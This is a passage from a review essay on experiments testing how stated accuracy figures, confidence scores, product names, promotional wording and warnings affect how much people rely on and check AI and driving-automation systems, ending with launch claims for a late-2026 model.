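Rechkemmer and Yin varied both the stated accuracy and the confidence scores shown with each speed-dating prediction. Participants saw either low scores (0.5 to 0.8) or high ones (0.8 to 1). Some scores were badly miscalibrated. One model had scores above 0.8 but was right only 55% of the time in the first half, while another had scores below 0.8 and was right 95% of the time.

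Before any feedback, high confidence scores raised people's belief in the 55% model's predictions by 7.2 points, well over twice the effect of a high stated accuracy, but did not reliably make people switch to the model's answers. After feedback, confidence scores had no detectable effect on switching, stated accuracy had a small effect (0.19 standard deviations), and observed accuracy had a large one (0.75).

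Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat an accuracy figure as a fact and a confidence score as only an estimate. They also caution that the effect on belief could be partly an artefact of the questions. Participants saw a confidence score between 0 and 1 and then reported their own belief on the same scale, so they may have anchored on the score.

High confidence scores raised belief more when the stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. A strong general claim about accuracy may therefore make people more likely to trust unreliable confidence scores.

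Because each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, this experiment provides little evidence about whether people use scores to choose between outputs. People did so in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, as described by He and colleagues. They switched to predictions with high confidence scores more often than to predictions with low scores or none. This helps only if the scores are reliable. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, the scores of one of the four models were clearly related to whether its predictions were right, with a correlation of 0.64. For the other three, the correlations were between 0.18 and 0.28 and could have been due to chance.

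People may also depend more on confidence information when they feel they have little time to verify advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, confidence information did not help people use automated advice more accurately or decide faster, but the paper notes that studies that did find a benefit had given participants another task to do at the same time. If people do depend more on confidence scores when they feel short of time, miscalibrated scores are most dangerous to those least able to notice that the scores are wrong.

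### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of figures. In an experiment by He and colleagues, stating an accuracy of 75% had no effect compared with giving no figure. Yin and colleagues found the same for 60% and 70%. People given no figure may already assume that a system is moderately accurate, in which case only a much higher figure would change what they do. But this can't explain why 90% changed behaviour in the speed-dating experiments and not in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's.

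Expertise may explain the doctors' results. A doctor can look at a lesion and judge whether a suggestion is plausible, and the odds that Schulz and colleagues' doctors would switch were about twice as high when the suggestion was correct. The speed-dating participants had much less to go on, so the model's reputation mattered more. But expertise does not make people immune to changes in trust, since the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust in the AI was high. None of these experiments gave experts and novices the same task, so the effect of expertise can't be separated from the effects of differences in the task, the figures and the stakes.

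Experience with the system explains more. The effect of a stated figure shrank after a single feedback screen in the speed-dating task, and the effect of Mayer and colleagues' descriptions faded with use. Barg-Walkow and Rogers's participants worked with their aid for days. These results broadly fit the updating model, with one exception. The model predicts that the gap between two people given different claims shrinks at the same rate whatever they observe, but Rechkemmer and Yin found that, after feedback, a higher stated accuracy increased switching only if the observed accuracy was also high. People may ignore a claim once it has been discredited, or they may follow a model only if they think it is better than they are.

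For users who seldom learn which outputs were wrong, the larger effect before feedback may be the better guide, even after months of use.

Participants in the speed-dating, loan and skin-lesion experiments all answered before they saw the AI's answer, so this cannot explain why the results disagree. It does limit how far the results apply. Rechkemmer and Yin accept that their findings might change if people saw the prediction first, but argue that answering first should affect all their groups alike, so the comparisons between groups still hold. That argument supports their finding that stated accuracy has an effect, but not their estimate of its size. People who have already committed to an answer have a reason to examine a conflicting one, whereas people who ask a chatbot for a summary usually have no answer of their own to compare it with, so a capability claim could matter more to them.

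Yin and colleagues recommend having people answer first to help them judge how much to trust a model, because it shows them how good they themselves are at the task. The experiments may therefore have included a safeguard that ordinary users lack.

### Switching answers is not checking them

Most of these experiments measure reliance by how often people switch to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it, which is a poor measure of how well they check its output. Participants in the speed-dating task, for example, had no records or experts to consult. They could reread the profile, but the experimenters did not record whether they did. The measure also leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, including those where both are wrong.

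Schoeffer and colleagues point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that switching to an AI's answers more often can improve people's results without improving their judgement. Suppose a person disagrees with an AI on 10 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on seven. If the person switches on three questions at random, they will get 4.2 of the 10 right on average. If a higher stated accuracy leads them to switch on five at random, they will average 5. They are no better at spotting the AI's errors, and they now accept 1.5 of them on average instead of 0.9. To tell whether a claim has weakened oversight, an experimenter needs to count switches to right and wrong answers separately, but Yin and colleagues reported only the overall rate.

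Research on alarms includes a measure closer to checking. Mayer and colleagues distinguish acting on a warning from relying on the absence of one. For example, a driver who changes lanes without looking because a blind-spot alarm is silent is relying on the absence of a warning and has skipped a check. Barg-Walkow and Rogers measured both kinds of behaviour and found few differences between people who had read different reliability figures. This is some evidence against the idea that inflated figures reduce checking, but people in the study used the aid repeatedly over several days.

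The idea of switching is also hard to apply to a language model's output, because a document such as a 20-page brief isn't one answer to accept or reject. The brief may contain 29 accurate quotations and one invented one, and the lawyer may rewrite half the text without opening a source. Lijo's test recorded lookups and missed errors instead of switches, but its reviewers were language models, not people.

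These experiments also present the figure differently from how users ordinarily see it. Yin and colleagues' participants read "We previously evaluated this model", followed by a percentage, from researchers who had nothing to sell. People may discount the same number in an advertisement. But a company's claim may come with a familiar brand, a demonstration and a colleague's recommendation, none of which the experiments included. Participants also saw the figure with every prediction, whereas a user might read a launch post once and forget the number.

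The stakes were also low. In the speed-dating experiment, a wrong answer cost at most 10 cents. Yin and colleagues caution that the results might differ when the stakes are higher, as in a doctor's life-or-death decisions. People could then check everything regardless of what the vendor says, or they could look harder for a reason to trust the system.

All of these experiments assign people a system, so they don't measure how accuracy figures affect which system people choose. Yin and colleagues describe a study by Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between pairs of fictional models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Stated accuracy, the size of the training data and the source of the algorithm were among the features that influenced their choices most. An organisation might buy a tool because of its advertised accuracy and then set aside too little staff time for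 review. Its employees could then miss errors even if they had never seen the figure.

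## Experiments that vary names and promotional wording

Most product claims contain no number. A name such as "Autopilot", or a photograph of a relaxed driver, suggests what a system can do but gives no success rate, so the claim is hard to prove wrong. Researchers have studied such claims most closely in cars.

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on some roads while the driver remains responsible. The Society of Automotive Engineers calls this Level 2 on its scale of driving automation, which goes up to Level 5. To use such a car properly, the driver has to supervise it, watching the road the whole time and being ready to take over without notice. An experimenter can describe the same real car in two ways, keep all the facts the same, and film what drivers do.

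### One car with two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, varied the name and description of a driving system given to 90 drivers from the Washington, DC area who had never used a Level 2 system. Everyone drove the same Cadillac, with its logos covered, and used its Super Cruise system. Half learned about the system as "AutonoDrive", from material that stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. The other half learned about it as "DriveAssist", from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. In each half, some read a brochure, some watched a video, and some rode with a researcher who demonstrated the system on a freeway.

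Both versions included the important safety information and neither contained anything false, but they differed in emphasis. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice. The driver smiled with her hands behind her head, and at one point used both hands to open a bottle of water. In the DriveAssist video, she kept her hands in her lap near the wheel.

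When questioned before they drove, all but two of the 90 participants knew that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. But the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in the car in 7 of 18 situations that involved controlling speed and staying in lane, including some that the system couldn't handle, such as slowing down for a tollbooth. They were also more confident in all eight situations that threatened a collision, such as a deer walking towards the car's lane. Super Cruise is not a collision-avoidance system, and Singer and Jenness thought it unlikely to do enough by itself in most of those situations.

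The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat, hold a phone conversation or drive faster than usual while using the system. Singer and Jenness tested for differences only in the direction they had predicted, which makes significant results easier to get. But responses to the other 11 control situations tended in the same direction, so the overall pattern is fairly convincing.

This experiment is the best evidence that accurate facts can mislead people if the emphasis is promotional. Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024) conclude in the journal version, *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, that accurate technical information does not guarantee understanding.

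The AutonoDrive drivers were more confident in the system both in situations it could handle and in situations it could not. In Lee and See's terms, the promotional material raised trust without improving its resolution, so drivers had no better idea of when they would need to step in.

No group received neutral material, so it is unclear how much the AutonoDrive version raised confidence and how much the DriveAssist version lowered it. This doesn't matter for questions that have a correct answer. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group correctly said that the system does not respond to vehicles alongside the car, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group.

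### What the drivers did on the road

Participants drove about 31 miles on a freeway with a researcher in the passenger seat. AutonoDrive drivers had both hands away from the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for DriveAssist drivers. They had their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54% for DriveAssist drivers. The difference in hand position was largest near the start, when the figures were 81% and 61%.

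These figures show that drivers were confident in the system, but not that they failed to supervise it. Super Cruise permits hands-free driving and uses a camera to track the driver's eyes, with an alert if they leave the road for several seconds. A driver who folded their arms but watched the traffic was using the system as its maker intended. Singer and Jenness did not report how much each group watched the road, which would have been a better measure of supervision.

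They did record how drivers reacted when the car stopped steering. Near the halfway point, the car reached the end of the area where Super Cruise works and handed back control without advance warning, beeping and flashing a red light on the steering wheel. About one driver in five took more than four seconds to take hold of the wheel. The proportion did not differ significantly between the AutonoDrive and DriveAssist groups (p = .22).

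This result is weak evidence that the wording made no difference. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% of drivers took more than five seconds to respond, compared with 6% in the other group, though with 76 drivers in the analysis the gap is only about six people. The researcher also often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened their response times. Other drivers may have delayed because they expected the researcher to say something.

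Seeing the system demonstrated had a clearer effect than the branding. Drivers who had ridden with the researcher kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had read the brochure and 49% for those who had watched the video. They were also the least likely to respond to the handover within four seconds (p = .043). Yet they held much the same beliefs as the other drivers about what the system could do. Watching it work for several miles may have put them at ease without giving them false beliefs about it.

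Software companies also demonstrate their products. But most people watch launch demonstrations as recordings, and the drivers who had watched a video kept their feet near the pedals the most.

### Experience corrects only the beliefs it tests

Before the drive, the two groups differed significantly in all eight collision situations, but afterwards they did so in only three. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist drivers became more confident in five of the eight, while the AutonoDrive drivers' answers about collisions hardly changed. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve also rose, from 27% to 62%.

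Participants saw the car perform well for about half an hour on a quiet road in dry weather. Almost nothing on the drive could show them how it would react to a deer or a sharp bend. Singer and Jenness suggest that a good general impression of the car made the drivers more confident in abilities they had never seen tested.

Beggiato and Krems got a different result in a 2013 experiment that Singer and Jenness describe. They gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. One description was accurate, another left out potential problems, and the third added problems that did not exist. Participants then completed three simulator drives over six weeks.

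Participants' beliefs about what the system could do became more accurate, whichever description they had read. But trust rose in the groups that read the accurate or overly negative description, and fell in the group whose description left out problems. By the end, that group trusted the system least. Expectation violation predicts this pattern, but the updating model does not.

The most likely reason for the difference is that Singer and Jenness's drivers seldom encountered anything that could prove them wrong. Beggiato and colleagues later had 15 people drive the same route with adaptive cruise control 10 times over two months. The drivers tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never encountered on the road. When nothing goes wrong, people can therefore keep overestimating a system or lose track of limitations they once knew.

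### An experiment that counted collisions

Körber, Baseler and Bengler used a driving simulator in Germany to study a Level 3 car, which drives itself under limited conditions and alerts the driver to take over when it can't continue. Until then, the driver may do something else. The 40 participants first received an introduction designed to either raise or lower their trust, then took a 17-minute highway drive with another task to do.

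Participants whose introduction had raised their trust spent less time looking at the road and instruments. When an obstacle appeared and the car signalled them to take over, they took 1,154 milliseconds longer on average than the other group. A car at 100 km/h covers about 32 metres in that time. Six people in the higher-trust group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. With 20 people in each group, all six collisions would fall in the same group by chance only about 2% of the time.

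However, the groups differed in more than the wording they read. *Driver Research*, an article from the simulator maker FAAC, describes how Körber and colleagues prepared the two groups. The written introductions were nearly identical, but one described a takeover as possible at any time and the other as possible but unlikely. The lowered-trust group saw an extra film clip of a takeover. In a practice drive, they had to take control at short notice to avoid a broken-down vehicle, while the raised-trust group practised on an empty road.

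The lowered-trust group had therefore practiced almost the same emergency that came later, which may explain much of the difference in reaction times and collisions. The experiment shows that how people are introduced to a system can affect safety, but it does not show that promotional wording alone caused six crashes.

Accounts of the study also conflict over which group more often overruled the car when a takeover was optional. According to the study's abstract, the odds of overruling it were between 3.65 and 5 times higher in the raised-trust group. But Singer and Jenness describe that group as less likely to intervene, and Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* (2019) reports that the lowered-trust group took control 2.5 times more often. The abstract may have the groups reversed. *Do you trust me?*, a paper on how drivers respond to automated evasive manoeuvres, cites earlier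 evidence that people with lower trust are more likely to take over. The conflict does not affect the collision result, but it makes the figures on overruling unreliable.

Trust may affect how much people watch the road even when there is no emergency. Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, surveyed 90 people and put the 20 most trusting and the 20 least trusting in a simulator. The trusting drivers watched the road less and spent more time on other activities. But they did not assign trust at random, and the groups differed in other ways, including sex: 14 of the most trusting drivers were men, while 14 of the least trusting were women. The simulated car also did not need supervision, so it was reasonable to look away from the road.

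### What a name can do by itself

Singer and Jenness changed the system's name together with the wording, the pictures and the presenter's manner, so they cannot say how much the name mattered. Researchers can ask about names separately in surveys. According to their review, Nees found in 2018 that consumers associated "Autopilot" with more automation than the names of other Level 2 systems. In 2020, Teoh found that people were more likely to consider various non-driving tasks safe with a system called Autopilot. Abraham and colleagues found that a system's name also influenced whether people thought the driver or the car was responsible.

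These surveys show that people draw conclusions from names, but they don't show that the word "Autopilot" alone produced those conclusions. Autopilot is a real Tesla product, so the answers may also reflect advertising, news reports or lawsuits about Tesla's cars. People may also drive more or less cautiously than their answers suggest.

After their drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group still overestimated the system more than the other group did. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they realise it is misleading. This is possible, but the people who noticed the exaggeration may not be the ones who overestimated the system.

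Singer and Jenness recalled that their participants often arrived expecting the car to do more of the driving than it could, although the recruitment advertisement had said only that it could accelerate, brake and stay in its lane. The training appears to have corrected these expectations.

Outside experiments, people may never receive the correction. In another study that Singer and Jenness describe, researchers questioned salespeople for six car brands in the Boston area without revealing why they were asking. Many of the salespeople described safety-critical systems inadequately or inaccurately. Buyers who hear only the salesperson's description benefit little from a manufacturer's careful wording.

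### Descriptions of AI outside cars

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues tested whether people do better simply because they believe an AI is helping them. Participants solved word puzzles, and some believed that an AI was adapting the task to support them, although there was no AI. These participants expected to perform better, and they still thought they had benefited afterwards. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles.

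Kloft, Welsch and colleagues then tried to lower such expectations in *AI Enhances Our Performance, I Have No Doubt This One Will Do the Same* (2024). Participants had to tell letters apart quickly. Some read that an AI would improve their performance and others that it would make it worse, although again there was no AI. Both groups had high expectations. A model of their decisions suggested that people gathered more information before answering when they had the sham AI.

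This is the opposite of what one would expect if believing in an AI made people careless, but the sham AI produced nothing to check, so participants had no mistakes to overlook. More relevantly, people may already have a general optimism about AI that one unfavourable description doesn't remove.

In *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs About AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues told people that a chatbot had caring, manipulative or no motives, and then let them talk to it. People who believed that it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The experiment did not test whether people noticed false statements.

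*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring oversight. The researchers made three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. In the first experiment, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

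The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. But average trust in the models' answers was lower after the companion video (4.31) than after the tool video (4.77). Presenting an AI as human-like is therefore different from presenting it as accurate, and a plain description of what a tool is good for may increase trust more.

In the second experiment, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One response said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that diving there is banned.

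People agreed with Theta about 75% of the time whether they had seen the machine, tool or companion video or none. The group averages ranged from 74.4% to 76.6%, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = .487). The companion video had again changed what people believed about language models, but it apparently did not change how readily they accepted an answer.

The machine video affected only how people judged self-contradictory responses. Those who had watched it agreed with 57% of these responses, compared with 62% for participants overall, and were no less willing to accept consistent ones. Describing how a system works may therefore help people notice signs that its output is unreliable without making them more suspicious in general.

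However, Chen and colleagues made self-contradictory responses correct as often as they were wrong, so noticing contradictions and rejecting more of those responses would not by itself have raised participants' scores. Theta also cited no sources. The experiment measured how attentively people read and whether they agreed with the model, but not whether they verified anything.

The null result also supports only a limited conclusion, because none of the videos advertised Theta or promised accurate answers. Morabito and colleagues did promote the model that participants then used, but neither study tested whether an exaggerated product description makes people check facts less.

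### From driving to reading and coding

The effect of names and promotional wording on beliefs probably carries over from driving to other uses of AI. In both settings, a short description can change what people think a system can do, and the change can last after they first use it. The effect on how well people supervise a system is less certain, even in driving.

Reviewing text or code also differs from driving. A driver has to watch continuously and may have only a few seconds to act, whereas a lawyer can spend an hour opening every source. The slow reactions in Körber and colleagues' simulator have no close equivalent in reviewing. The nearest equivalent to looking away from the road is accepting a paragraph without opening the case it cites.

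Physical danger may also keep drivers alert. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that people in a simulated Level 3 car trusted it less, monitored it more and took over more often when the drive was riskier. The risky drive always came second, but this order probably doesn't explain the result, because both groups in Manchon and colleagues' study came to trust their car more as they used it. Someone summarising a report at a desk isn't in physical danger, and a mistake may harm someone else. Promotional wording could therefore influence readers more than drivers, although none of these experiments compared the two.

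On the other hand, developers' claims may influence experienced chatbot users less than the study material influenced Singer and Jenness's participants, who were new to the system and had read the material shortly before they drove. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may barely remember what its developer promised, and has seen it make obvious mistakes.

But many mistakes in text are not obvious. The Cadillac beeped and flashed a red light when it stopped steering, whereas an invented quotation looks just like a genuine one. Some faults in code crash the program or fail a test, but others, like those Dissanayake and colleagues studied, stay hidden.

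People who review AI text may therefore be more like the drivers in Singer and Jenness's study, whose beliefs were rarely tested, than those in Beggiato and Krems's, whose beliefs became more accurate as they drove.

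## Experiments that add warnings and limitations

If users seldom discover an AI system's errors themselves, developers could warn them in advance. Chatbots carry notices that they can make mistakes, and some developers publish error rates, known weaknesses or examples of failure. But a warning can make people doubt a system without helping them find its errors. In Singer and Jenness's study, drivers whose training stressed the Cadillac's limits had less confidence in it, even in situations the car could handle.

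### Doubting everything or doubting the right things

Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of each, or 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A warning then makes the user more sceptical of everything, so they accept only 60% of each. They now accept six fewer wrong answers, but also 24 fewer right ones. If they check the answers they doubt instead of discarding them, 24 of the extra checks will find no error.

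The warning might instead improve the user's discrimination, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They would still accept 72 right answers but only 12 wrong ones. An experimenter who counts only the wrong answers people accept can't distinguish this from general scepticism.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally often. In the example, general scepticism leaves the ratio at 1, while getting better at telling good advice from bad raises it to 1.5.

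Their 400 US participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. For the LSAT questions, the advice was right about half the time. One group saw plain advice, and the other three saw one of these changes:

- a disclaimer after every piece of advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information"
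- red and pink highlighting on words the model was less certain of
- an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out

When people's first answers to the LSAT questions differed from the advice, they responded as follows:

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
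| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer reliably improved the ratio (p = .04). Across all groups, people gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. But people who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from two questions, and Bo and colleagues ran enough comparisons that one p-value of .04 could easily be luck. The disclaimer did not reliably improve the ratio for the jars, and final LSAT scores did not differ significantly between the groups. It is also unclear how the disclaimer would have worked. Because it was the same on every answer, it could help people tell right answers from wrong ones only by making them think harder, yet of the three changes, it added the least to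 the time people spent on the advice.

### The notice under the chatbot

ChatGPT's own notice did worse. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Some saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

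The notice may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also followed so little of the advice that a warning could hardly have lowered the amount further. And because every case fitted both diagnoses, Kıyak and colleagues measured whether students took advice, not whether they caught mistakes. Weak evidence suggests that the notice made students think more. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = .059).

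In everyday use, people see the same notice for months. Bo and colleagues caution that users may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, as they do with repeated false alarms. Neither trial lasted long enough to test this.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their June 2026 review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they examined. In Bo and colleagues' trial, a disclaimer changed which LSAT advice people followed but did not significantly lower their ratings of how accurate the advice seemed. These results don't fit well with the review's description of the trial as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

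The review also describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues that supports the claim better. A warning about AI as a source of information lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements an AI had generated.

### Stressing the risk of error

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested both error rates and general warnings. Participants sorted images of fictitious tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. For the first 60 images, a simulated AI suggested an answer. It was wrong on 10 images, which all had the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then sorted another 25 images without the AI.

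In the first experiment, 175 university students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments recruited 198 and 243 participants online. These participants all read that AI can help reduce human error, and some also read that it is "not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but worked without AI throughout.

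The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
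| 3 | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The averages from the first experiment are consistent with this, but the wording accounted for only about 4% of the variation in errors (partial eta squared = 0.043). The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, in the second half of the AI-assisted images.

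Earlier results on wording also conflict. Vicente and Matute describe work by Kim and Song in which people who read that an AI had an 80% accuracy rate or a 20% error rate trusted it less and accepted fewer of its suggestions than people who read no figure. Which of the two figures they read made no difference. Lacson and colleagues, however, found that presenting accuracy rather than error rates did affect how people used a diagnostic aid.

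The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment (p = .005, partial eta squared = 0.039). In the third, the same warning had no significant effect while the AI was on. The simple average of the two effects is a reduction of about eight percentage points, so the true benefit is probably modest and smaller than the one measured in the second experiment.

Over the first 60 images in the third experiment, participants who worked without the AI made about 1.9 mistakes each. Those who used it made about 3.8 if they had read the warning and 3.9 if they had not. Participants who had read the warning still followed about a third of the AI's wrong suggestions, even though they could have found the right answer by looking at the image.

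Most AI users knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 85% of AI users who had read the warning reported noticing errors, as did 81% of those who had not. In the first experiment, the group that read no figure made the most mistakes, even though its later estimate of the AI's error rate was the most accurate (22%, compared with a real rate of 17%). A warning that AI can be wrong may therefore only tell people what they already know.

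Where the warnings did help, they seem to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. In the first experiment, all three groups made mistakes on only 5% to 7% of equally difficult images when the AI was right. But the task made this easy, because someone who doubts every suggestion and looks carefully at every image will reject the wrong suggestions and keep the right ones. **General doubt helps people tell right from wrong suggestions only if they have a check that works, and use it.** A lawyer can open every cited case, though that takes much longer than looking at a coloured image. Bo and colleagues' participants were not supposed to look anything up, so they could only reason harder.

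Following an AI's mistakes may also make people worse at catching later mistakes. In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, people who had used it without a warning still repeated its typical mistake significantly more often than people who had never used it. Those who had read the warning did not differ significantly from either group.

Warnings can mislead people. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

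### Specific limitations and examples of failure

A developer can also describe where a system tends to fail. In theory this should help more than a general warning, just as the firm with 1,000 outputs saved money once it knew which ones were difficult. According to Blanchard and colleagues' review, Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions in three domains and found that people detected more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues call this approach promising but say the evidence is limited. However, Vicente and Matute report that participants in a study by Vered and colleagues still followed an AI's wrong advice after learning about its limitations and likely sources of error.

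Ventura and colleagues compared five introductions to their skin-lesion AI. One group saw no examples. A second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident predictions, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. Participants then rated 15 predictions.

Only this disclosure had a reliable effect on trust ratings, and it raised them. The group that read about the limitation gave an average rating of 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for the group that saw no examples. Admitting the limitation may have made the AI's makers seem honest, or the extra information may have made the system feel familiar. The group that saw both examples without the limitation gave an average rating between the other two and did not differ significantly from either, so the disclosure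 itself may not have caused the rise.

It is also unclear whether the disclosure improved calibration. Ventura and colleagues measured how far people's trust was from six benchmarks of the AI's performance. This distance differed significantly between the limitation and no-example groups on three of the six. But in every group, average trust was statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy of the predictions people had seen.

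The set of cases people saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust ratings, and the introductions added 5.4%. For calibration, measured as the distance between people's trust and the AI's performance, the cases explained about 31% of the variation and the introductions added only about 3%. The calibration figures overstate the effect of experience because the AI's performance differed between the sets of cases, so the distance would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings.

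Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, perhaps because they never learned which predictions were correct. They also could only judge the predictions, not verify them, so the results don't show whether disclosing a limitation makes people check more.

Showing people an example of failure could make a limitation easier to recognise. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested ways to prepare people for an email assistant that was meant to highlight meeting requests but was right only half the time. Some participants saw four example sentences with the assistant's verdict on each, including a request it had missed, "Can we discuss in the morning?" These participants rated their understanding of the assistant at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for those who did not see the examples.

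Other participants saw a gauge showing that the assistant was 50% accurate. They expected it to be right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% among people who had not seen the gauge. Even an explicit accuracy figure therefore only partly corrected their expectations.

In a second experiment, 325 people used the assistant to handle 20 emails. One version mostly made false alarms, and the other mostly missed real requests. Both were right on 10 of the emails, but people rated the version that made false alarms as about 71% accurate and the other as about 58%. Preparing people for mistakes made them more willing to accept the version that missed requests. Kocielnik and colleagues were studying whether people accepted the assistant, not how well they checked it, and a user who accepts an assistant that misses requests may not look for the ones it missed.

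Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less, but they note that a bad first impression can put people off a useful system. Neither Ventura and colleagues nor Kocielnik and colleagues showed people a clearly labelled mistake and then counted how many errors those people caught. It is still uncertain whether examples of failure help people tell correct output from incorrect output or only make them more sceptical.

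### Making people work for the answer

A designer can make people think before they accept an answer, instead of telling them to be careful. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, participants followed wrong advice 56% of the time, and leaving the LSAT answers unstated reduced this to 37%. This drop was larger than the one the disclaimer produced, but the improvement in the ratio was not statistically significant (p = .09).

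For the jars, participants saw the steps of a calculation but had to do the last one themselves. When the advice would have helped, the share who moved their estimate towards it at all fell from 91% with the plain version to 67%. When it would not have helped, the share fell from 85% to 57%. The ratio of the first share to the second rose from 1.07 to 1.18. When Bo and colleagues counted only moves of more than halfway towards the advice, the ratio fell from 1.32 to 1.01. Both changes in the ratio could be due to chance. The extra work therefore seems to have made people more sceptical of all the advice, although some may have kept their own estimate to avoid doing the sum. Relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate, participants also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw the plain version.

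Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced overreliance, and note that it can also improve how well people and AI perform together. Participants in the trials by Bo and colleagues and by Kıyak and colleagues all answered first, so they already had this safeguard.

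Developers can also make answers easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people tended to rely less on wrong answers that came with sources. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Checking takes less effort with a source, so it can be worthwhile even for someone who still believes an inflated accuracy figure.

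## What benchmark announcements and documentation tell users

Participants in the experiments on warnings read a sentence or two written by a researcher. Users of a real AI model can read launch posts, tables of benchmark scores and long technical documents. To decide what to check, they need to know how often the model makes mistakes on work like theirs and what those mistakes look like.

### Three launches in late 2026

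OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. ("Aligned" means behaving as developers and users intend.) The post's opening paragraph reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model copes with unfamiliar environments; and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, opens with a simpler claim: "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you."

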